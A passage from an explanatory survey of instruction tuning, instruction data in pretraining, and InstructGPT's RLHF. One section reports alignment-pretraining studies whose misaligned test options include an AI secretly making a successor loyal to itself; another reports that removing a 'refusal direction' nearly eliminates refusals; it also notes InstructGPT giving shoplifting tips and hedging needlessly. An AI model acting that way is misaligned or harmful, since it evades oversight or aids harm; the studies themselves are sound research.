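In the first three rows, tuning on other tasks helped the model about as much as putting examples in the prompt. The base model could already translate French and knew the trivia, so tuning seems mainly to have replaced the examples as a way of conveying the task. On the inference dataset, examples didn't help the base model, but tuning added 8 points, which may reflect a real gain in skill or just a better way of conveying the task.

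FLAN also beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples, although Wei and colleagues based this count on the FLAN templates that did best on separate development data. T0, with about a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3, matched or beat it on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

FLAN gained little on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence. It beat its base model on only three of seven such tests of common sense and pronoun reference. Wei and colleagues explain that instructions are largely redundant when the task is the same as ordinary language modelling. Instructions can even lower accuracy. FLAN and T0 both did worse than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but T0's median accuracy rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Webson and colleagues removed the instruction.

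Super-NaturalInstructions reports the largest headline gain. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 for word overlap on 119 held-out English tasks, compared with 30.2 for the T5 model it started from and 52.1 for the much larger InstructGPT. A T5 model that Wang and colleagues trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3. The untuned T5 scored only slightly higher than a program that copied the answer from one of the prompt's examples (28.5).

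Tk-Instruct had an advantage, however, because the test prompts had the same layout as its training prompts, with a long definition and two worked examples, although the tasks were new. T0 had learned from short prompts without examples, and it scored only 32.3 on the same test. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difference in prompt style caused the low score.

Whether a small model outperforms GPT-3 can also depend on details of the prompt. Mishra and colleagues reported that BART, with 140 million parameters, scored 32 on unseen tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-3. Their full instructions included examples of wrong answers, which seem to have greatly lowered GPT-3's score. Without those examples, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART 35.

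### More tasks or more examples

Training on more kinds of tasks generally helped. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of task clusters from one to seven (11 datasets to 39), FLAN's average score on three held-out clusters rose from 49.9 to 63.5. Sentiment analysis was the only added cluster that didn't help. They added the clusters in order of size, so the experiment can't show which ones contributed most. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one also raised the average by almost 10 points.

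Adding examples of the same tasks had much less effect. Wang and colleagues found that performance stopped improving after about 64 examples per task, but rose by a roughly constant number of points with each doubling of the number of tasks, up to all 757. We would expect this if the model is learning how descriptions relate to tasks, because a thousand translations under a single instruction provide roughly one example of that relation. Radford and colleagues had made a similar argument about datasets in general.

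Mishra and colleagues trained BART on growing numbers of tasks, with and without instructions. Performance on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks only when the instructions were included.

The upward trend continued to 1,836 tasks in the Flan Collection, except in the smallest model. However, scores on tasks in the training mixture peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in the larger models. The tasks also differed greatly in value. Longpre and colleagues started from an equal mixture of sources, removed one source at a time, and tested the model on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Removing FLAN's few dozen datasets lowered the score by 1.6 points, while removing the far more numerous tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions lowered it by 0.5.

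One easy way to add variety was to reverse existing tasks, so that the model receives an answer and writes the question. When Longpre and colleagues left out these reversed tasks, accuracy on MMLU fell from 50.3% to 41.7%, although performance on familiar tasks barely changed. With everything included, their 3-billion-parameter model also outscored copies of the same model tuned on the older collections, which reached between 35.6% and 46.1% on MMLU.

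### Why tuning hurt FLAN's smaller models

Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and compared each with its untuned version on 13 held-out tasks. Tuning substantially improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving less for new tasks, while a large model has room to learn both the tasks and how to follow instructions.

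Later results make this explanation hard to accept as it stands. Tuning improved even the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 on held-out tasks. In the Flan Collection, only the smallest T5 model got worse on held-out questions before the number of tuning tasks reached the full 1,836, so forty tasks are unlikely to use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters.

Webson and colleagues point to two differences between T0 and FLAN. T0 builds on T5, whose pretraining on restoring missing text is often more effective than next-token prediction, the only kind of pretraining FLAN's base model had. T0's prompts were also more varied. In one, the user says he is an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether he can merge two questions. They left the question of which difference matters to future work, so the harm to small models is best treated as a finding about FLAN's set-up.

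Among models that benefited from tuning, larger ones still did better. Tk-Instruct improved steadily with larger versions of T5, though training on more tasks could partly make up for a smaller model. A 770-million-parameter version trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter version trained on 128 tasks.

### Does the wording matter?

To test whether FLAN needed instructions, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned two other versions on the same data. For one, the training examples contained only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation. For the other, the name of the task and dataset came before each input. Tested with normal instructions on four held-out task clusters, these versions averaged 37.3 and 46.6, compared with 55.2 for FLAN.

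Part of that gap may be due to unfamiliar prompts, because neither version was tuned on instructions. The researchers tested the second version more fairly by giving it dataset names again, but it still averaged only 47.0. Natural wording therefore seems to help a model generalise to new tasks, as well as distinguish the training tasks.

Evidence is mixed on whether training with more wordings of each task helps. In FLAN, using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference. In T0, going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised median accuracy on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and made accuracy depend less on the test prompt's wording on 7 of the 11. GPT-3 was sensitive to wording by comparison. On one inference dataset, its published prompt gave 58.8% accuracy, while nine other wordings had a median of 53%, close to guessing.

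Models also need training on the form of instruction they will later receive. Wang and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter model on definitions alone and another on pairs of worked examples alone. When tested with definitions, the first scored 45.0 and the second only 22.4, although the second scored 49.3 when tested with examples. A model trained on both did reasonably well with either. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that mixing prompts with and without examples in training improved performance on both kinds, even in a fairly small model.

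### The objection that models learn only the format

Mishra and colleagues found that BART scored 7 on classification tasks when the prompt gave a one-sentence command and 50 when it also included the full task definition. A definition explains the task, but it usually also lists the permitted labels, and a model that answers with one of those labels will often be right by chance.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested how much of instruction tuning's general success this could explain. They fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions and altered the instructions in two ways.

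First, they simplified the definitions. For classification tasks, they kept only the labels. For example, one task asks which of two sentences makes a short story incoherent, and its simplified definition was just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-text answers, they removed the definition entirely. A model trained and tested this way did almost as well on held-out tasks as one with the full definitions.

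In the other experiment, they kept the definitions unchanged but gave the model examples during training whose answers had the right form but were wrong. With up to 50 training items per task, this model performed about as well on held-out tasks as one trained with correct examples. With 200 or more items per task, correct examples gave a slight advantage.

On their held-out classification tasks, the untuned model gave a permitted answer 27% of the time and was right 13% of the time. After tuning on a single item from each training task, it gave a permitted answer 97% of the time and was right 43% of the time. Picking a permitted label at random would be right 42.6% of the time, so nearly all of the gain could have come from the first part of the loss described earlier.

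Two other studies found that models need little of the instruction. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) divided the definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions into eight kinds of content, covering the input, the action and the output. According to Kung and Peng, the study could remove most of this content without lowering performance. Webson and Pavlick found that T0 outscored untuned T5 on natural language inference by about 13 points with proper instructions and by about 14 points with templates that added no words, so much of T0's gain didn't depend on being told what to do.

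These results seriously weaken the common argument that a model must have understood its instructions because tuning raised its score on unseen tasks. A classification score can support that conclusion only if it is compared with a guessing baseline. But the results don't show that instruction tuning teaches nothing else.

The prompts with simplified definitions still contained two correct worked examples, which can convey a task without any definition. Definitions matter much more when there are no examples. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a model trained and tested on definitions alone scored 45.0, while one given only a short name for each task scored 21.2. Labels probably account for some of that difference too, but not necessarily all of it.

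With more training (200 items per task), Kung and Peng's model also did better than guessing, reaching 52% on classification. T0 scored 34% on the same test, worse than guessing, because over a third of its answers weren't permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to permitted labels, it scored 51.3%. So T0's poor formatting concealed its skill at the tasks, which is the opposite of what the objection would predict. T0's original evaluation only compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, so learning to give a permitted answer can't account for the gains there.

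Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, without training it further on their dataset. Its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they simplified the definitions, so it was evidently using them. They did not test any model with more than 7 billion parameters or any trained on human preferences, so their results provide little evidence about larger assistants.

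Learning to answer in the requested format is part of following instructions. A user who asks for "yes" or "no" wants one of those words, and the base model usually failed to give either. Format is a small part, though, and getting it right is little evidence that the model can do an unfamiliar task.

### How later datasets differ

All five collections reuse tasks that researchers designed for other purposes, often with short answers that a program can score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own data is biased towards short responses. Few people ask a chatbot to do some of these tasks, such as judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A later section covers how models trained on the FLAN and T0 data did with real users' prompts.

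In a 2024 update of their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe more recent instruction datasets as consisting largely of open requests and conversations. People wrote the responses in some of these datasets, such as Dolly, whose 15,000 examples include brainstorming and creative writing. In others, such as Alpaca, which has 52,000 examples, a stronger model wrote them. Some developers also ask the stronger model to explain its reasoning so that a smaller model can learn from the steps. The loss is the same as above, but a response may now be a page long, so matching a short list of labels accounts for much less of the loss.

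## Putting tasks and instructions into pretraining itself

Instruction tuning happens after pretraining, but developers can also mix labelled tasks or instructions, such as translation exercises and questions with answers, into the web text used for pretraining. This is called multi-task pretraining. Researchers first tried it to raise scores on standard benchmarks. Many developers now use it to prepare a model for instruction tuning, so some models that people call "base models" have already been trained on examples of following instructions.

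### T5 and the mixing proportion

In T5's text-to-text format, mixing tasks just means mixing datasets, and restoring missing stretches of web text can count as one more task. The difficulty is deciding how often to draw from each dataset. Sampling in proportion to size would have made nearly every example web text, while sampling equally would have repeated the small datasets so often that the model memorised them. Raffel and colleagues therefore counted each dataset as having at most $K$ examples when setting the sampling rates, as Wei and colleagues later did for FLAN. With $K = 2^{19}$, the web text counts as about 524,000 examples however large it really is.

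Raffel and colleagues compared such mixtures with their usual method of pretraining on web text and then fine-tuning a copy of the model for each task. The usual method scored 83.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Equal sampling scored 76.1, and the best mixture scored 81.9. The best limit depended on the task. English-to-French translation, which has a huge dataset, kept improving as $K$ rose, while scores on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, were highest with the lowest limit they tried.

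They then fine-tuned the models on each test task after the mixed training, which removed most of the difference:

| Data in pretraining | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 83.3 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Web text and all the tasks | 83.1 | 71.0 | 27.1 |
| Web text and all the tasks except the one tested | 82.0 | 71.7 | 26.9 |
| Tasks only | 79.9 | 65.4 | 26.8 |

Adding labelled tasks to pretraining made little difference after fine-tuning, but leaving out the web text considerably lowered language understanding scores. Raffel and colleagues still used multi-task pretraining for the final T5 models, partly because it let them monitor performance on the tasks throughout training. They gave the larger models a higher proportion of web text, expecting these models to memorise small datasets more easily.

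### When more tasks help

Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Muppet*, concluded that earlier mixtures had contained too few tasks. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which they trained BART and RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT) on 46 datasets with 4.8 million labelled examples. Most tasks had their own output layers, so the models didn't have to work out the task from an instruction.

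Training on so many kinds of task was unstable at first, partly because their losses differ in scale. A model that guesses evenly among $n$ options has a loss of $\log n$, which is 0.69 for a yes/no question but 10.8 for a token from a vocabulary of 50,000. Aghajanyan and colleagues divided each loss by $\log n$ to make the losses comparable, and combined examples from several tasks in every training step.

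To test the effect of scale, they trained copies of RoBERTa on 10 to 40 datasets, plus one on all of them, and then fine-tuned each copy on five test datasets. With fewer than about 15 datasets, the extra training stage usually made results worse. Beyond a turning point between 10 and 25, adding datasets helped. Results improved most on small test datasets. The smaller RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 87.8% on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only from 87.6% to 88.1% on the much larger MNLI. BART's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 84.1% to 75.9%, even though the added training data included HellaSwag.

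Later that year, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *ExT5*, added 107 labelled tasks, totalling 18 million examples, to pretraining, starting from an updated T5 recipe that had none. They found that two web examples for every labelled one worked best for small models, and chose four to one for larger models. Training on labelled tasks alone again did much worse.

They first tried to pick the most useful tasks by fine-tuning a model on pairs of task families. In 38 of 56 cases, adding another family gave worse results than spending the same computation on the original family. Summarisation was especially harmful to other tasks. But these measurements were a poor guide to pretraining. Pretraining on a mixture of the 48 most promising tasks gave a SuperGLUE score of 76.4, compared with 76.1 with no tasks, 77.0 on average with 55 random tasks and 79.9 with all 107. Using all 107 in a separate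 stage after pretraining, as in *Muppet*, gave 78.1.

This comparison probably overstates the value of variety, because the full collection included SuperGLUE's own training data. Some tasks outside the collection also improved. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 26.5% to 36.4% in the base-sized model, but English-to-German translation hardly changed. The benefit on SuperGLUE shrank with model size, from 3.8 points in the smallest model to 0.4 in the largest. However, the largest model already scored above the human baseline of 89.8 without the extra tasks, so it had little room to improve.

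These early experiments show that labelled tasks in pretraining can make a model easier to adapt. They provide little evidence about instruction following, because the researchers fine-tuned their models on labelled examples of each test task before measuring performance on it.

### Writing instructions from the pretraining text

Existing datasets cover a limited range of subjects. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) avoided this limit by generating tasks from the web text. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to read a passage and write instructions and responses based on it. A page about volcanoes might get a question about lava and a request for a summary, each with an answer.

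Their corpus had 200 million pieces of web text, or about 100 billion tokens. They added around five instruction-response pairs to each of 40 million pieces and left the rest unchanged. This produced 200 million pairs, or about 10 billion tokens. The new models then learned to predict all the text, not just the responses.

With the same number of training tokens, a 500-million-parameter model trained with the generated pairs averaged 46.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for one trained on ordinary web text. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 49.7 and 48.6. As a control, Cheng and colleagues mixed web text with only the data they had used to train Mistral to generate the pairs. That model averaged 44.4, but a single yes/no test accounts for its low score, and on the other eight it did slightly better than the model trained on web text. The generated pairs therefore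 seem to help more than the original datasets alone, though the gains are small.

A second experiment helps to show where such gains come from. Cheng and colleagues continued to train Llama 3 8B on biomedical abstracts mixed with general instructions:

| Further training | Average on biomedical tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.6 |
| Plain abstracts and general instructions | 58.4 |
| General instructions only | 58.6 |
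| Abstracts with generated pairs, and general instructions | 61.3 |

General instructions alone, without any biomedical text, produced 5.0 of the 7.7 points gained, and the generated pairs added the other 2.7. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from better handling of the questions rather than from medical knowledge.

### Instructions in published training recipes

Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) states that, as with earlier Qwen models, pretraining included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to improve in-context learning and instruction following. It doesn't give the amount. Alibaba also used Qwen models to filter the pretraining corpus and generate some of it. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that Alibaba used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 for both tasks. A base model can therefore learn from text written by an assistant model even if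 the data contains no conversations.

Many developers now add instructions during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. The Allen Institute for AI has documented this in detail for its open models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced a mid-training mixture that included FLAN data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that this data made up 17 billion tokens across 57 million documents.

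*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mixture of 100 billion tokens that includes FLAN data (5.0%), examples from the instruction-tuning set Tülu 3 (1.1%), and written-out reasoning from other models. The stated purpose of the instruction data is to "prime models for instruction-tuning". The developers replaced the special markers that separate chat turns with blank lines, so a Tülu conversation looks much like ordinary text.

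The Olmo developers ran many short trials to choose the proportions. They typically trained an existing model briefly on a candidate source mixed with web text, then compared it with a model given only web text. They tested promising sources in full-sized mixtures and fine-tuned the resulting models on instructions to see whether the gains remained. Adding more question-answering and instruction data did not always help. A mixture that favoured these over maths, code and reasoning scored 72.5 on open-ended question answering, slightly below the final mixture's 73.1, and its maths score was 30 points lower.

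A further constraint is that good data is scarce and models may see it repeatedly. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) studies this for specialist text, but the same problem could arise with instructions. It splits the loss on unseen specialist text into the training loss, which falls as pretraining continues, and a gap between training and test loss, which grows as the model memorises repeated examples. For a given mixing proportion and $N$ tokens of pretraining, this gives roughly

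$$L_{\text{test}}(N) \approx a N^{-\alpha} + b N^{\beta}$$

where $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted to experiments. The second term eventually outweighs the gains in the first, so the best proportion depends on how long pretraining will last. A proportion that works well in a short trial may be too high for a full run.

### Do early instructions improve later instruction following?

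It is useful to compare models that see instructions early with models that don't, after both have had the same instruction tuning. Cheng and colleagues compared their 500-million-parameter models this way, tuning both on data from the Flan Collection. The model that had seen instructions in pretraining soon scored higher on MMLU's exam questions and kept improving. They suggest that the two stages work better together when their tasks are similar.

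But exam scores are weak evidence of whether a model can keep to a word limit. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) also points out that the experiment didn't test whether the advantage remains after the heavy reasoning training that many models now receive. Cheng and colleagues' result is best read as evidence that early instructions make later tuning faster.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained small models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them further on a target dataset, and then fine-tuned them on a different dataset. They varied how much of the target dataset they included in pretraining. In the most detailed comparisons, the target dataset was text about music and the final dataset was about chemistry.

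When the middle stage continued until the models stopped improving, seeing music in pretraining had almost no effect on their music loss. But after the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. Feng and colleagues then fixed the total amount of music, so any music added to pretraining was taken out of the middle stage. Moving music into pretraining made the models worse at it immediately after the middle stage, but they still retained it better at the end.

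Feng and colleagues also used FLAN's instruction data as the target. Models that saw some of this data in pretraining reached a better trade-off between retaining it and learning chemistry or music. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the researchers judged them by loss because the models' accuracy on tasks was close to chance. The results support the idea that instructions seen early are harder to erase, but don't show that a model follows them better.

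The advantage may also appear only in later training. *OctoThinker* (2025) compared mid-training mixtures with and without 1% instruction data. The models trained with the instruction data performed better during the reinforcement learning that followed, but only after 150 to 200 steps. A test right after mid-training could have missed this difference.

### Training on text about AI systems

Pretraining text that contains no instructions can also influence how a model behaves as an assistant. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model learns from such text how an AI assistant is likely to behave.

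Researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion of mid-training data. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other. Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model itself. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not those in questions drawn from a textbook.

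| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action on the article questions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI. Adding the documents only in mid-training, the last tenth of base-model training, achieved most of the benefit.

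*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), trained another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and gave a third neither set. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

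On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on documents about AI mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

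The two studies therefore agree that these documents affect answers to questions similar to them. Both also found that training on documents about misaligned AI can leave the final model no worse, or even better. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose fewer misaligned actions after later training than the one trained on ordinary data. Both papers mention that bad examples may make it easier for later training to target the behaviour.

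The main disagreement is over how broadly the effect applies. Tice and colleagues measured it mainly with multiple-choice questions, so their results don't establish that it would appear in realistic conversations or agentic work. OpenAI's negative results aren't conclusive either, because it used about a sixteenth as much synthetic text, inserted it in one block after pretraining, and followed it with a different kind of training. OpenAI suggests that more documents or earlier exposure might have worked better. There is good evidence that pretraining text can have lasting effects on a model's answers to similar test questions, but not that it determines how a finished assistant acts.

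### Which "base" models are evidence about plain text?

Researchers often use base models to find out what a model learns by predicting ordinary text. If the pretraining data included instructions or conversations with assistants, good instruction following in a base model is weak evidence that models learn it from ordinary text. The same problem affects experiments, described in a later section, that draw out instruction following with very little tuning.

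In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning strengthens a base model's existing ability to refuse.

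They also looked for a "refusal direction" in the models, the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and on harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat version's direction to the base version made it refuse more often, and removing that direction nearly eliminated refusals. In LLaMA 1, adding the direction also increased refusals but removing it had little effect, so fine-tuning may have changed that model's refusal mechanism more.

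Critics questioned whether Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense. Both came out after ChatGPT, so their web data could contain its refusals. The Qwen result is especially hard to interpret because the Qwen2 report mentions instruction data in earlier models. Google had also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could make harmful answers less likely.

These explanations don't work as well for LLaMA 1. Its web data predates ChatGPT's release, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in short, blunt sentences rather than the long moral explanations of its chat version. Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, refused 13%. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming it didn't understand or couldn't help. People turn down harmful requests in ordinary text, and a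 model that predicts what an "assistant" would write can learn this.

Ordinary text is probably enough to teach some refusal, but the polished, chatbot-like refusals of newer base models probably come partly from chatbot text or instruction data. The difference between 13% and 48% can't be attributed to the data alone, because the models also differ in ability and Pythia often wrote nonsense.

Similar caution applies to tests on "held-out" tasks. OLMo 2's final base models were trained on millions of FLAN examples, so a researcher who tunes one on some FLAN tasks and tests it on others isn't testing it on new tasks. Open releases partly solve this problem. The OLMo 2 developers published their training data and thousands of intermediate versions of the models, so a researcher can choose a version from before mid-training and search its data for instructions. That earlier data may still include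 chatbot conversations posted online, so even a version from before mid-training isn't guaranteed to have been trained only on human writing.

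## Fine-tuning on what users ask for and prefer

FLAN, T0 and similar projects built their instructions from tasks that already had datasets. OpenAI instead started with prompts its customers had typed. To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues paid people to write good responses to such prompts and to rank model responses. They then trained GPT-3 to produce the kind of response that people ranked highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

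### InstructGPT's three steps

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors did the labelling. Few people had been sending plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it followed them badly, so the labellers also wrote prompts. They based some of these on uses that people had described when applying for access.

| Step | Training prompts | What people supplied | Model trained |
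|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 (11,295 from labellers) | A written response | GPT-3 |
| Reward modelling | 33,207 (6,623 from labellers) | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses | A separate model with 6 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 (all from customers) | Nothing further | A fine-tuned GPT-3 from the first step |

The first step was ordinary instruction tuning on new data, with 16 passes through the demonstrations. The model's loss on unseen demonstrations rose after the first pass, but people preferred versions trained for longer, so predicting a labeller's exact words is evidently a different skill from writing a response the labeller likes.

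In the second step, the reward model learns to give each response a score $r$. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a labeller prefers the first response. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and a labeller prefers an explanation to a list of similar questions. If the reward model scores the explanation 1.5 and the list 0.5, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the explanation's score relative to the list's.

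A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged the loss over them. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset instead, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

In the third step, the model writes a response to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Apart from a term for pretraining text, which a later section covers, the quantity to maximise is the average of

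$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ are the probabilities of the response under the model in training and under the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from that starting point, because the reward model's scores become less trustworthy as it does. With $\beta = 0.02$, as in InstructGPT, the penalty subtracts about 0.14 from the reward for a response that has become 1,000 times as likely.

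Unlike demonstrations, which show only good responses, rankings can also mark down a fluent response to the wrong task, the kind of error base models tend to make.

All this fine-tuning took far less computation than pretraining. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that training on this scale mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The next section examines this idea.

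### What the labellers preferred

Labellers compared the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, then the supervised model, and the models trained with reinforcement learning highest. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. The prefix was a reasonable attempt, since two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best one.

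Labellers also preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, probably because it did what people asked more often. The small model was not more knowledgeable or better at predicting what happens next, and it scored 55% on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, compared with 78% for GPT-3. Labellers marked InstructGPT models as attempting the wrong task less often than GPT-3 and as meeting explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often. On tasks that should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of responses, and GPT-3 in 41%.

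The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, most of which weren't phrased as instructions. The results were much the same.

### Do academic tasks cover what users want?

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using about a million examples from each. They chose the version of each model that scored highest on their reward model, then compared both with the supervised model from the first step.

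| Model (175 billion parameters) | Win rate against the supervised model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 26.8% |

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models were better than plain GPT-3, but only about as good as GPT-3 with the prefix.

The win rates against the supervised model are more useful here because they exclude the effect of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations improved a model more than fine-tuning on 896,000 examples of academic tasks. More academic examples would probably not have closed the gap, since the FLAN model's reward had levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

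Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Classification and question answering, which academic datasets favour, made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing accounted for 46% and brainstorming for 11%. They also think academic datasets have less varied inputs than real users provide.

So the number of tasks in a collection is a poor measure of its coverage. A collection can have 60 datasets and still consist largely of ways to pick a label or extract a short answer, with no requests like one for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. Tuning on such a collection does teach a model something about instructions, since the FLAN and T0 models beat GPT-3. But it may also teach the model to treat instructions as requests for short, checkable answers.

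The supervised model had an advantage because it had learned from the same group of labellers who judged it, and partly from the same source of prompts. The experiment also predates the much larger Flan Collection. It doesn't show that academic tasks are useless, and Ouyang and colleagues expected the broadest model to come from combining both kinds of data.

### Other languages and code

Over 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. If the training had taught the model only how to handle particular English requests, it shouldn't have helped with other languages or code.

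Ouyang and colleagues give a few examples in which fine-tuning did help. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When asked what a list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

Given a similar request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote about the frog mostly in English, leaving in the Swedish word "groda". Unlike the French prompt, the Swedish one didn't specify a language for the reply. The model's ability to follow stated instructions had carried over to Swedish, but it hadn't learned to reply in the language of the request without being told.

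This is weak evidence. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred. GPT-3 could also already do some of this, and answered the question about code in about half its attempts.

### Mistakes that remained

InstructGPT sometimes responded as if a false premise in the prompt were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few prompts with false premises.

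It also hedged. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody can accurately predict this and listed the unknown factors before giving the likely outcomes. The researchers suspect this came from their own guidance, which told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may therefore have favoured cautious answers, and the reward model would have learned to do the same.

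Another weakness was handling several constraints at once, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. About a quarter of the training prompts contained at least one explicit constraint, so a lack of constraints in the data probably does not explain this, but combinations may have been rare.

### Whose preferences?

InstructGPT learned from contractors' interpretations of customers' prompts, and usually from only one interpretation of each prompt, because most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor. In the labellers' guide for the final evaluations, helpfulness included "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it".

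These people weren't representative of users. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). The customers weren't representative either, since OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

The researchers also influenced the model's behaviour by telling labellers to put helpfulness first during training. For the final evaluations, they told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave tips. This was good instruction following, which its training had rewarded.

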